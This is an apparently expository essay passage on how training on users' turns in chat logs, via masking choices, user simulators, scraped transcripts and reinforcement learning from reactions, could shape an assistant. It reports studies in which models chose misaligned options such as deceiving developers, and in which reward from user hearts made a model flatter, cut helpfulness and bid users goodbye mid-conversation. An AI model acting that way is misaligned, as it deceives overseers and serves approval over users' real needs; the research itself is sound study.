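Another researcher questioned the general rule because models often improve when they also train on related side tasks. Pretraining relies on this, so learning to predict requests might help a model answer them. The first researcher replied that he was thinking mainly of experiments, and that he would be mildly surprised if a missing mask often caused strange behaviour in commercial products.

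In experiments, researchers often want to teach a model one narrow behaviour without disturbing the rest, and some have found this easier with a mask, especially when most of the tokens aren't the assistant's. They often train a small add-on instead of all the model's weights, and learning to predict the user's words may use up the add-on's limited capacity. The same system message may also appear in many transcripts, and without a mask the model learns to recite it.

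### Models trained to write the user's side

Some developers build user simulators, models that write the user's side of a conversation, so that they can test or train an assistant without recruiting people. To train a simulator, they reverse the mask that other developers use to avoid producing such a model. In the invented exchange, the three tokens of "You useless thing" get a one and those of "Fixing it now" get a zero.

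In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a simulator called UserLM-8b on WildChat's conversations with ChatGPT. They started from a pretrained Llama model with 8 billion weights and used 343,951 English conversations. GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the user wanted in each conversation. The simulator learned to predict each user turn from this summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a special token that ends the conversation after the last reply. A conversation with five user turns therefore gives six training examples.

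The usual alternative is to prompt an ordinary assistant model to play a user. Naous and colleagues compared the two approaches in several ways, three of which are shown here.

| Simulator | Kept to the user's role | Detector's rating as human-written | Accuracy in ending conversations (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked to play a user | 38.9% | 3.3% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked to play a user | 80.2% | 0.0% | 15.3 |
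| Llama3-8b-Instruct, asked to play a user | 63.3% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| UserLM-8b | 94.0% | 80.2% | 63.5 |

In the first test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. A simulator failed if it then gave an answer. Assistant models playing the user failed in roughly 20% to 60% of conversations. The F1 score in the last column runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both stopping too early and continuing too long.

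GPT-4o also did worse as the assistant when UserLM-8b played the user, scoring 57.4% in simulated coding and maths conversations, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user. UserLM-8b phrased its requests less directly and added demands during the conversation.

Naous and colleagues say they removed near-duplicate conversations, but they don't describe a filter for toxic ones in the main text of their paper. They warn that UserLM-8b could be more prone to toxic language than an ordinary assistant because the pretrained model it started from probably had no safety training. The training data may also contribute, because UserLM-8b was trained to imitate any abusive user turns left in the data.

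In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) aimed to reproduce the way users criticise and praise assistants. They also used WildChat, but kept only conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had classed as non-toxic. They then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label 238,636 user turns that followed an assistant's reply. It marked 14.15% as critique (pushback, corrections and complaints) and 1.26% as praise.

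The new simulators write a hidden assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5, before each user turn. The researchers compared them with simulators trained on user turns alone and with ordinary models asked to play users. With either kind of training, most models criticised at more realistic moments than an ordinary model of the same size. Among models with 12 billion weights, the F1 score was 67.1 for the ordinary model, 74.4 for the simulator trained on user turns alone and 73.0 for the simulator with hidden assessments. Gemini playing a user scored highest, at 79.0, but Gemini had also supplied the labels and judged the results. The test treated praise as a lack of criticism, so it doesn't show whether the simulators learned when to praise.

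Critique outnumbers praise by about 11 to 1 in these logs, even with toxic conversations removed. A model trained to write the user's turns will learn to predict roughly that ratio. This is one way training could produce the expectation of a negative user that Amanda Askell thinks she has noticed in newer Claude models. However, a complaint about a wrong answer isn't abuse, and masking the user's turns would remove the direct training to predict criticism.

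How a simulator behaves can also affect an assistant that never trains on the logs. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small assistant in conversations with different simulators. In comparisons by 283 people, the copy trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' turns beat the original assistant 58.1% of the time. The copy trained with a model playing a user beat it 50.6% of the time, which is no clear improvement.

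The assistant and the simulator have separate weights, so this experiment doesn't show whether one model can keep the two roles separate. It does show that a simulated user's behaviour can affect how an assistant later treats real people. If a simulator learned to insult the assistant after a mistake, the assistant would be trained on conversations containing those insults, even though it never had to predict them. What it learned from them would depend on which replies the developer rewarded.

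### Imitating only satisfied users

In 2019, Hancock and colleagues built a self-feeding chatbot that kept learning from its conversations after release. It estimated how satisfied the user was. When the conversation seemed to be going well, the user's replies became new examples for the chatbot to imitate. When the chatbot seemed to have made a mistake, it asked the user for feedback and learned to predict that feedback as a separate task.

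Imitating the user made sense here because the chatbot made casual conversation, in which both sides do much the same thing. One person's remark about a hobby can be a good example for another's, whereas a request for help is a poor example of an answer. The satisfaction estimate also filtered hostile turns. An insult would usually signal dissatisfaction, so the chatbot would ask what it had done wrong instead of learning to repeat the insult, but crude jokes from a cheerful user would probably have passed the filter.

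### Whether the user's voice reaches the assistant

Because a model uses the same weights for both speakers, learning an insult from users' messages could make it more likely to use that insult in its own replies. Suppose the model's score for "useless" is s in the assistant's turn and s + u in the user's turn, where s is a shared weight and u is what the model has learned about users in particular. The probability is σ of the score, as in the earlier example with one attention head. If s is −4 and u is 1, the probability of "useless" is 0.047 in the user's turn and 0.018 in the assistant's turn.

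Now suppose we train on one user turn that contains "useless", with a step of size 1. The gradient is −0.953 for both weights, so each rises by 0.953. The probability of "useless" rises to 0.251 in the user's turn, as intended, but also to 0.045 in the assistant's turn, because both turns use the shared weight.

If the loss also covers the assistant's replies, every reply token that isn't "useless" lowers s slightly, and about 34 of them undo the rise. These tokens don't affect the user-only weight u, so the model can go on predicting insults from users while it unlearns them as the assistant. Training on whole conversations therefore doesn't have to blend the two voices. The correction is weaker if the data contains long user turns and very short replies. It is also weaker if the markers are missing or wrong, because the model then has no reliable u.

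The fine-tuning studies mostly fit the idea that a model keeps the user's voice separate from the assistant's. Chatterjee and colleagues' models and Shi and colleagues' models often answered requests better after learning to write them, including in tests where a judge rated whole answers. Those ratings should have dropped if the user's voice had regularly appeared in the replies. In Hewitt and colleagues' poetry experiment, the model wrote in verse mainly when the request resembled the ones it had trained on, which shows that a model can tie a way of writing to its context. But an assistant that insulted one user in 10,000 would score nearly the same on all of these tests as one that never did.

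Training on one speaker's words also appears to change how the model handles the other's. The most direct evidence comes from Chatterjee and colleagues, who set the weight on the reply to zero, so that the model learned only to write requests. The model trained on their largest dataset did better than the pretrained model on every test except AlpacaEval, while those trained on the two smaller datasets improved mainly on IFEval. These were improvements in following instructions, and nobody reported that the models sounded like users.

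Ordinary masked fine-tuning on the assistant's replies also lowered the probability the models gave to users' requests, even though the mask excluded those requests from the loss. Hugging Face suggested that unmasked models restate the prompt more often, which would be a mild form of leakage into the assistant's replies, but it was guessing at the cause of a test result.

The results for assistants playing users are harder to interpret. GPT-4o slipped back into answering questions in about 61% of conversations, which may reflect the setup rather than a failure to keep two voices apart. Developers who ask an assistant to play a user normally have it write in the assistant's turn, with an instruction to pretend. If that was done here, the model may have followed the role marker over the instruction, which would be evidence that role markers strongly influence a model's voice. Naous and colleagues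 also found that a simulator trained from a pretrained model predicted real users better than one trained from an assistant, so earlier training as an assistant has effects that later training on user turns doesn't fully remove.

Learning to write the user's turns therefore does change the assistant, but the measured changes are mostly small differences in how well it does its tasks. If the user's turns are hostile, the most likely effect is that the model gets better at writing insults in those turns. That would matter if someone used it to simulate users, or if it continued past its own reply and wrote the user's next message. The assistant's own replies could also become insulting, as the anecdote suggests, but training on plenty of civil replies under correct markers also teaches the model not to insult users.

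A developer could check for this kind of leakage with little effort by training copies of a model with λ_U at 0, 0.2 and 1 on logs that include hostile turns, then measuring the probability of the same insults after the user's marker and after the assistant's. If the markers keep the two roles separate, only the probability after the user's marker should rise with λ_U. The developer would also have to sample many replies to frustrated users, because a model could learn to reply with a user's contempt without repeating any of the user's words.

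## Pretraining on conversation logs

A developer can mask a user's words only if the software can identify them. In SFT, the chat template or the list of messages supplies this information. A scraped web page has neither, so pretraining software treats a chat transcript pasted into a forum post like any other text and computes the loss on every token of the page, including the title, the user's messages, the assistant's reply and the comments underneath.

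Developers can mask tokens during pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) kept harmful documents in one model's training batches but excluded every token in those documents from the loss. Excluding only the user's side of a scraped transcript would be harder, because sites label speakers differently, if at all. Developers also have little reason to try, since the model is meant to learn from all kinds of writing at this stage.

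### What each part of a transcript teaches

Suppose a user posts the invented exchange on a forum under the title "It never gets upset". The loss over the page's T tokens splits into the user's words (U) and the assistant's (A), as before, and everything else on the page (R):

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\left[\sum_{t \in U}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \sum_{t \in A}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \sum_{t \in R}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

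As in fine-tuning without a mask, the insult is an imitation target in the user's voice.

The first sum trains the model to predict what people write to chatbots, including how often they are abusive. Suppose that after a certain kind of failed answer, a share q of the transcripts continue with an insult, and the model gives an insult the probability p. The average loss on that prediction is

$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

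which is smallest when p equals q. If two in a hundred such transcripts continue with an insult, training pushes the model towards expecting one 2% of the time. That is the rate in the training data, which may differ from the rate in ordinary use. People probably post a transcript because something unusual happened in it.

The model can also learn what tends to come before an insult. Zeng and colleagues compared about 721,000 assistant turns with the user turns that followed and found that users were more likely to be hostile just after an apology. This held for 20 of 23 models. The apology need not be the cause, since assistants apologise after mistakes and mistakes annoy people. Models that apologised more often received less hostility overall. But a model trained to predict both sides of a conversation would learn the pattern whatever its cause, and might come to predict anger after its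 own apologies. The "criticism spirals" that Amanda Askell described could come from this kind of learning, although nobody has traced them to it.

The second sum trains the model to predict how AI systems reply. Ordinary SFT does this too, but with the reply placed after the marker for the model's own turn. On a forum page, the reply belongs to a character called ChatGPT or "the bot", and the model in training may come from another company. What the model learns about that character affects its conduct as an assistant only if it draws on the same character in that role. The third sum, which covers the comments and title, teaches the model what onlookers thought of the exchange.

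### How transcripts reach a training set

Some large collections of real conversations are free to download. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record their conversations. They collected a million conversations with over 2.5 million turns, including a wider variety of potentially toxic uses than the other datasets they compared. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users question chatbots' answers.

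In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations from public links that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had created to share their chats. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* used a version filtered by language, in which 94,086 of 129,584 conversations came from ChatGPT and only 911 from Claude. A model trained on this version would learn mostly about how people treat ChatGPT.

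Developers also deliberately include conversations in midtraining. The report on the open model *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 1.1 billion tokens from Tulu 3, a dataset made for SFT, in a midtraining mixture of 100 billion tokens. The report classes this material as synthetic, so the dataset isn't simply a log of users' behaviour. But a developer could add real logs at the same stage, and the usual midtraining loss would train the model to predict the users' words.

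Shared links can also reach a training set through web crawlers, programs that copy pages automatically. Until the summer of 2025, ChatGPT users who shared a conversation could tick a box that let search engines list it. Fast Company counted almost 4,500 conversations in Google's results, and many users seem to have misunderstood the box or ticked it by accident, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore*. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reports that a researcher collected around 100,000, a figure OpenAI did not dispute when asked.

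OpenAI removed the option and, as Search Engine Land reported, began working to remove the listed conversations from search results, but this doesn't delete copies made earlier. The marketing firm Growtika, in *ChatGPT Chats Were Indexed, Then Removed From Search, But Still Remain Online* (2025), counted more than 100,000 shared chats still in the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had also listed shared Grok conversations, and that Grok's share button carried no warning that conversations could become public. Meta's AI app published shared chats in a public feed, which search engines also listed.

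This evidence shows that crawlers could have copied the conversations, but not that any developer trained on them. Text in a search engine's index isn't necessarily in a training set, and most developers of leading models don't publish their pretraining data.

### What filters remove

Developers filter scraped text before training. Quality filters remove pages that look like spam or broken text, toxicity filters remove abusive or explicit material, and deduplication removes repeated text. All three could remove some hostile transcripts, but none was designed to find people abusing a chatbot.

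Zeng and colleagues' work shows how poorly a toxicity filter might do this. Of the turns that their word lists flagged, OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects harmful content, labeled only 10.2% as harassment or hate. Many of the word lists' flags were false alarms, so 10.2% is not the share of real mistreatment that the tool detects. Zeng and colleagues' estimates of how often each detector is right give a better figure.

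| Turns flagged by | Number | Estimated share that is mistreatment | Estimated mistreatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |
| Moderation labels only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |

A filter that removed every turn labeled as harassment or hate would remove about 2,200 of these 13,500 turns, or 16%. Most of what it removed would be something else, such as requests for racist jokes. "You useless thing" contains no slur or threat, so a filter for toxic content could easily miss it. Pretraining filters also usually score a whole page, so one insult in a long, helpful conversation may hardly affect the result.

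Sexually explicit conversations are more likely to be removed from datasets. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), a study of the web data used for AI, found that sexual role-play was a common use of ChatGPT but had mostly been removed from common public datasets. Pressing an assistant for sexual content accounts for a large part of the mistreatment in Zeng and colleagues' data, so ordinary insults might make up a larger share of the hostile turns that remain after toxicity filtering.

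Zeng and colleagues' detectors also flagged many repeated turns, with 37.4% of flagged turns exactly matching an earlier one. The 6,403 turns flagged as jailbreak attempts contained only 2,199 distinct texts, because users copy successful prompts from one another. Deduplication would remove transcripts posted several times, but if it compares whole pages, it would keep different conversations that contain the same insult.

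Some harmful text certainly survives in pretraining data. Minder and colleagues ran a safety classifier over a 500-billion-token sample of Dolma 3, the mixture used to pretrain Olmo 3. Documents containing 27.6 billion tokens, or 5.5% of the sample, scored 3 or higher on a harm scale from 0 to 5. That figure covers harmful text of every kind. There seems to be no published count of the chat transcripts in a pretraining set, or of the hostile turns in them.

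A rough calculation suggests that shared links alone contribute little. If 100,000 shared chats averaged 1,000 tokens each and all of them reached a training set of 500 billion tokens, they would make up 0.02% of it. If mistreatment were as common in these chats as in Zeng and colleagues' data, it would appear in fewer than one in a hundred user turns. Forum posts and released datasets would add an unknown amount.

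### What developers say about users' conversations

Companies with popular chatbots don't have to scrape conversations, because they already have them. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (28 August 2025), Anthropic asked users on its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could use their chats and coding sessions to improve Claude. Existing users had until 8 October to decide. Anthropic keeps data from users who agree for up to five years, compared with 30 days for those who don't, and says it won't use deleted conversations in future training. The change did not cover business customers or developers who use Claude through its API.

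*Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes this as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Previously, Anthropic trained on a user's conversations only if the user had turned the setting on. Now it may do so unless the user turns it off. According to Anthropic, incognito chats are excluded even when the setting is on. Conversations flagged for violating its usage policy or submitted as feedback may be used even when the setting is off, since Anthropic's notice on model training lists them as separate sources of training data. A user who rates a reply sends Anthropic the whole conversation.

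In the announcement, Anthropic says the conversations will help future Claude models with coding, analysis and reasoning, but it doesn't say at which stage of training they are used. It could be midtraining, SFT or reinforcement learning. Anthropic also says the conversations will make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate. An abusive conversation used only to train a separate detector would have no direct effect on Claude's weights.

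In a summary for the European Union, Google (2026) also lists users' interactions with Gemini as part of the model's training data, subject to Google's terms and users' settings. The summary doesn't specify whether these interactions are used in pretraining or at a later stage.

In August 2025, OpenAI listed information provided by users among the training data for GPT-5. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train on Europeans' questions to Meta AI and their public posts. Neither company said which stage of training the data was for.

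For the question of abuse, the training stage at which a log is used matters more than whether the terms permit its use. The user's messages will probably be masked from the loss in SFT, but probably not in pretraining or midtraining. Users can't tell from these terms whether a later model will be trained to write their words or only to answer them.

### The same conversations under different losses

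Andrej Karpathy's open training pipeline, nanochat, produced the small chat model described at the start, and its code shows how the loss changes from one stage to the next. Its function for tokenizing a conversation returns the tokens and a mask that marks the assistant's words. A copy of the midtraining script uploaded by drixo, *nanochatt / scripts /mid_train.py*, keeps the tokens and discards the mask, so every token counts towards the loss, whoever wrote it.

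The script's description is "Same as pretraining but simpler". Silberstein, whose online textbook works through nanochat, likewise says the model trains on both sides of the conversations, exactly as in pretraining. The loss also covers the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

In the original version of nanochat, SFT followed midtraining as a separate stage and applied the mask. This doesn't undo midtraining, because nothing in the masked loss specifically removes what the model has already learned about users' messages.

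A later fine-tuning script, *nanochat-train / scripts /chat_sft.py*, skips midtraining and starts directly from the pretrained model. It avoids training on users' words only if it applies the mask that the old midtraining script discarded. The name of a stage doesn't show whether it trains on those words, just as the name "SFT" didn't show this to the developer on Hugging Face's forum.

Nanochat's midtraining data consists of 460,000 general conversations from a dataset called SmolTalk, along with school maths, multiple-choice questions, spelling exercises and two passes over 1,000 invented conversations about the model's identity. The data probably contains very few hostile turns, though the pipeline shows what would happen to such a turn.

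### Experiments with text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether full-sequence training on text about AI systems changes how a later assistant behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The models differed mainly in the text about AI they were trained on.

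The researchers trained one model on the ordinary data. For a second, they used a list of keywords to remove text about AI and about hostile non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000. This removed 9.30% of the pretraining data. For a third and a fourth, they added synthetic news articles, research papers, stories and lecture transcripts, amounting to about 1% of the ordinary data. In one set, AI systems facing high-stakes choices did something harmful, such as deceiving their developers, and in the other they behaved well.

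The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with a well-behaved option and a misaligned one. Of these scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts, and the researchers had written the synthetic documents around them. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option before any fine-tuning.

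| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to scenarios the documents hadn't covered. The bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over. Removing the text about AI helped, but much less than adding good examples.

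All four models then went through the same fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by training on 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. When told in a system message to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI still chose the misaligned option only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

The harmful effect was less stable. After fine-tuning, the model trained on text about misbehaving AI did better than the ordinary model. In an earlier round of the project, with about a tenth as much synthetic text, it had done worse, at 60% against the ordinary model's 46% when tested without a system message. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

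Adding 500 million tokens of the good examples in the last 1% of the base model's training worked nearly as well as including them throughout. The fine-tuned model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time with the late addition, compared with 13.2% when the examples were present throughout. Conversations in a late training stage could therefore matter even if they are a tiny fraction of all the training data.

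These results come from a test that offers two options in a single turn, which is very different from having an assistant act on its own over many steps. Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once, and they didn't use the kind of reinforcement learning that leading developers now rely on. The good examples didn't protect against emergent misalignment either, which O'Brien, a co-author, has confirmed for fine-tuning on risky advice.

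OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a larger test with weaker results. Researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini and trained copies on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents. One copy got documents about well-behaved AI, another got documents about misbehaving AI, and a third skipped this step. All three then learned to reason through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, code and similar tasks, with no safety training.

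On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though their results were closer together. On seven tests of chat behaviour, the two copies that had read the documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On one test, the copy that had read about misbehaving AI did better than the copy with the good examples. None of the three was clearly better on average across tests in which the models acted as agents. The researchers suggest that reading about AI safety may make the subject more salient to a model, whether the AI in the stories behaves well or badly.

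This is the strongest reason to doubt that stories about AI have much effect on a finished assistant. The amount of text probably doesn't fully explain the result, since 340 million tokens is not far below the 500 million that were enough in Tice and colleagues' late-training runs. But the OpenAI model was more capable, and the researchers tried only one set of documents at one point in training. To isolate the documents' effect, they also left out the safety training that a commercial assistant would receive, which could strengthen or weaken that effect.

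Minder and colleagues found a lasting effect with a different kind of text. They added short first-person reflections, written to express a set of values, to about 10% of the pretraining documents. A special marker before each reflection showed that the assistant was speaking. They computed the loss on the documents and the reflections but not on the marker. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text.

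The models had up to 3 billion weights. All of them then went through the same SFT on single-turn conversations with new replies written in the same voice. The models trained on reflections from the start followed the intended values better than a model trained without reflections, and chose risky actions less often in unfamiliar dilemmas.

Another model received the same reflections only near the end of pretraining, with the documents repeated as masked context. It resisted jailbreaks at least as well but improved little on values. Among the larger models, it made risky choices at a rate 19 points higher than the model with reflections from the start. Both models had the same scored tokens, so the difference came from when and how the text appeared.

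The benefits also shrank when the SFT replies didn't express the same values in the same way. Pretraining had taught the model a voice, and later training had to connect that voice to the assistant. The replies in a scraped transcript may likewise have little influence on an assistant whose fine-tuning gives it a very different voice.

### From text about AI to logs of abuse

The documents in these experiments show AI systems making decisions or judging what they read, while a log of abuse shows a person mistreating one. The log's assistant turns may still have some of the same effect as Tice and colleagues' documents, because they too show how an AI system behaves under pressure. If the assistant stays useful without grovelling, the log is an example of good conduct, even though the user's turns are unpleasant. Removing the log would remove that example, and in Tice and colleagues' experiment,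 good examples did more than filtering.

These experiments included nothing equivalent to the user's turns in conversation logs. None of the researchers varied how people treated AI systems or measured whether a model came to expect hostility. A model could learn from logs that users are often rude and still choose the well-behaved option in every scenario, so the existing tests would not detect the change.

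The amounts also differ. Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training text, roughly fifty times the share estimated above for 100,000 shared chats. All of those documents concerned the behaviour being tested, whereas most logged conversations contain no abuse.

Tice and colleagues' filtered model is the closest thing to a test on real logs. Its keyword list would have removed many transcripts of people insulting named chatbots, along with science fiction, safety research and product news. The fall from 45% to 31% includes any effect of removing those transcripts, but the experiment can't separate it from the effect of removing the other material.

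## When the user's reaction becomes the training signal

In SFT, a masked insult can affect the weights only through the reply that follows it. Reinforcement learning adds another route, in which the model generates a reply, the user reacts, and the developer turns the reaction into a number that determines whether training makes the reply more or less likely. The model never has to predict the reaction, which isn't in its context when it generates the reply.

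### The advantage

Reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, makes higher-rated replies more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The advantage, A, is how much better a reply scored than expected in that situation. In the simplest method, policy gradient, the weights change in proportion to the advantage times the gradient of the reply's log-probability:

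$$\Delta\theta \propto A \sum_t m_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

m_t is the same loss mask as in SFT, and π is the model's probability for each token. If A is 1 for every logged reply, the update has the same direction as in masked SFT, and a negative A reverses that direction.

Suppose the assistant answers "You useless thing" with "Fixing it now", and the user then rates the answer. The developer's software converts a thumbs-up into an advantage of +1 and a thumbs-down into −1. The table shows the result of taking one step of size 1 on each token's score, starting from the token probabilities used earlier. For simplicity, the calculation treats all other possible tokens at each position as a single alternative.

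| Token | Mask | Probability before | After advantage +1 | After advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You, useless, thing | 0 | 0.05, 0.01, 0.10 | no direct change | no direct change |
| Fixing | 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| it | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| now | 1 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| (closing token) | 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Whole reply | | 0.090 | 0.194 | 0.035 |

The thumbs-down makes the reply less likely, and what replaces it depends on how users react to the other replies the model generates.

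Suppose a developer gives a reply a reward of −1 if the user's next message is hostile and 0 otherwise. After a failed attempt at a task, "Fixing it now" draws a hostile message 30% of the time, a grovelling apology draws one 10% of the time, and the model gives each reply half the time. The expected reward is −0.2, so the average advantage is −0.1 for "Fixing it now" and +0.1 for the apology. Training therefore makes the model grovel more, even though it is never trained to imitate the user's hostile words.

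A user who insults the assistant whatever it writes has no such effect. Every reply gets −1, so the expected reward is also −1 and the advantage is zero. This assumes that the developer compares replies to the same user in the same situation. If the software instead compares each reply with an average over all conversations, the insult counts against whichever reply came before it. These penalties would cancel out over many replies sampled from the current model, but a small batch may not contain enough replies for that to happen.

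### Learning from the next message

Most users never rate a reply, but many write another message. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use that message directly as the training signal in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, without ratings or a separate model to judge replies. Their method relies on the observation that a model can often improve its answer after reading the user's complaint.

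In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The assistant answers "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The software then takes the following steps.

1. It computes the probability of each token in the original reply, given the conversation up to that point.
2. It adds the complaint to the prompt, labelled as a future user message that should guide the answer, and computes the probability of the same tokens again. The model doesn't write a new reply.
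3. It subtracts the old log-probability of each token from the new one. The difference is that token's advantage.
4. It updates the model's predictions without the complaint in the context, raising tokens with a positive advantage and lowering those with a negative one.

If p_i is the probability of the reply's i-th token in step 1 and q_i is its probability in step 2, the advantage is

$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i$$

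In an example with invented numbers, the complaint lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.60 to 0.03, for an advantage of −3.00, and raises the probability of "YES" from 0.70 to 0.77, for an advantage of +0.10. Training then makes the comma less likely, which leaves more probability for ending the answer after "YES".

The complaint has even less direct contact with training here than a masked turn does in SFT. It isn't in the context of the predictions that training adjusts, and the software treats the probabilities from step 2 as fixed numbers, so no gradient flows back through the user's words. They affect the update only by setting the sign and size of each advantage. (The complaint does become ordinary context when the software processes the next reply in the conversation.)

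Kleine Buening and colleagues trained mainly on WildFeedback, a set of WildChat conversations selected for signs of feedback such as dissatisfaction or requests for a correction. About 14,000 of the conversations had a follow-up message, which gave around 50,000 replies to learn from. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the replies, so the models learned from users' reactions to other systems. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B trained on WildFeedback and on a random sample of WildChat of the same size.

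| Test | Before training | WildFeedback | Random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (answer quality) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Most of these gains are small, though Qwen3-4B improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, while getting slightly worse at maths and coding. Ordinary SFT on the same replies cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, partly because some of the replies came from weaker models. So the hindsight method does more than imitate the logged replies. None of the tests measured how the models respond to rude users.

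A later method makes the reaction an imitation target again. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) train AI agents on the results of their actions, such as tool outputs. Their model uses each result as hindsight and also learns to predict it. On customer-service tasks in a simulated shop, Qwen3-4B-Instruct completed 29.4% with hindsight alone and 38.7% when it also learned to predict results. If the same holds for users' messages, developers will have a reason to train assistants to predict angry reactions, which would mean no longer masking those words out of the loss.

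### What a bare insult would do

Some complaints, such as "I said YES or NO only", identify the mistake, but an insult such as "You useless thing" doesn't. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested follow-ups unrelated to the reply. When a user asked for an email to a teammate and then wrote "What is 27\*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout the email. When the user instead asked for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got large negative advantages. These were illustrative examples rather than a measurement over a whole dataset. The researchers did not test malicious follow-ups, and they warn that the method can't tell benign signals from adversarial ones.

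The effect of a bare insult therefore has to be inferred from the formula. It depends on how the model changes its answer when it reads "You useless thing" as guidance. If the insult makes no difference, the advantages are near zero and the model learns almost nothing from it. If the model treats the insult as evidence that its answer was wrong, it lowers the probability of that answer. That helps if the answer was wrong, but does harm if the user was just in a bad mood.

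The model could also become apologetic. Suppose the insult lowers the probability of "Fixing" at the start of the reply from 0.5 to 0.3 and raises the probability of "Sorry" from 0.1 to 0.4. A reply that began with "Fixing" gets an advantage of −0.51 on that word, and one that began with "Sorry" gets +1.39. Training then makes the model more likely to open with "Sorry" before any insult.

The method in effect trains a model to react to abuse one turn earlier. A model that grovels after an insult learns to grovel before one, while a model that stays calm has little to learn. Guey and colleagues found that the assistants they tested responded to abuse in very different ways, so training on the same hostile logs could affect models differently.

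Kleine Buening and colleagues also show mathematically that, under idealised assumptions, the method trains the model to maximise whatever the user rewards. If a user enjoys making an assistant grovel, the model would learn to grovel. But one of the simulated users in the experiments disliked filler praise and sycophancy, and training on such reactions should make a model flatter people less.

Style can change quickly under this method. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. Another model then chose the trained model's answers over the original's more than 85% of the time. The model learned only from that user, who was consistent, so the result is little evidence of what one hostile user among thousands could do.

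A researcher could settle much of this without training a model, by following the same replies with a bare insult, a polite correction, a rude correction and an unrelated question, and computing the advantages in each case. If the advantages after the insult resemble those after the unrelated question, the method mostly ignores abuse. The test should include correct replies, because those are the ones that training on an insult could make worse.

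### User ratings as reward

Companies also train on reactions simpler than messages. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains on whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained an assistant using the heart reactions that people can give to Meta AI's replies. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, so the researchers first trained a reward model to estimate the probability of a heart from a reply and up to ten turns of conversation. They then trained the assistant to write replies that scored well. Both models read the user's words, but neither is trained to predict them.

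Training also used a reward model for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and one for safety, with a weight of 0.3. Han and colleagues tried different weights for the hearts and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users. With a weight of 0.1, hearts became 9.7% more frequent and helpfulness scores fell by 4%. With a weight of 0.3, hearts became 28% more frequent and helpfulness scores fell by 16%. Replies also became more cheerful.

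People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and the model also learned to say goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version with the higher weight, which in some cases kept saying goodbye to users who were still writing. An assistant that learned from angry reactions might similarly end conversations early, because users can't complain once they have left.

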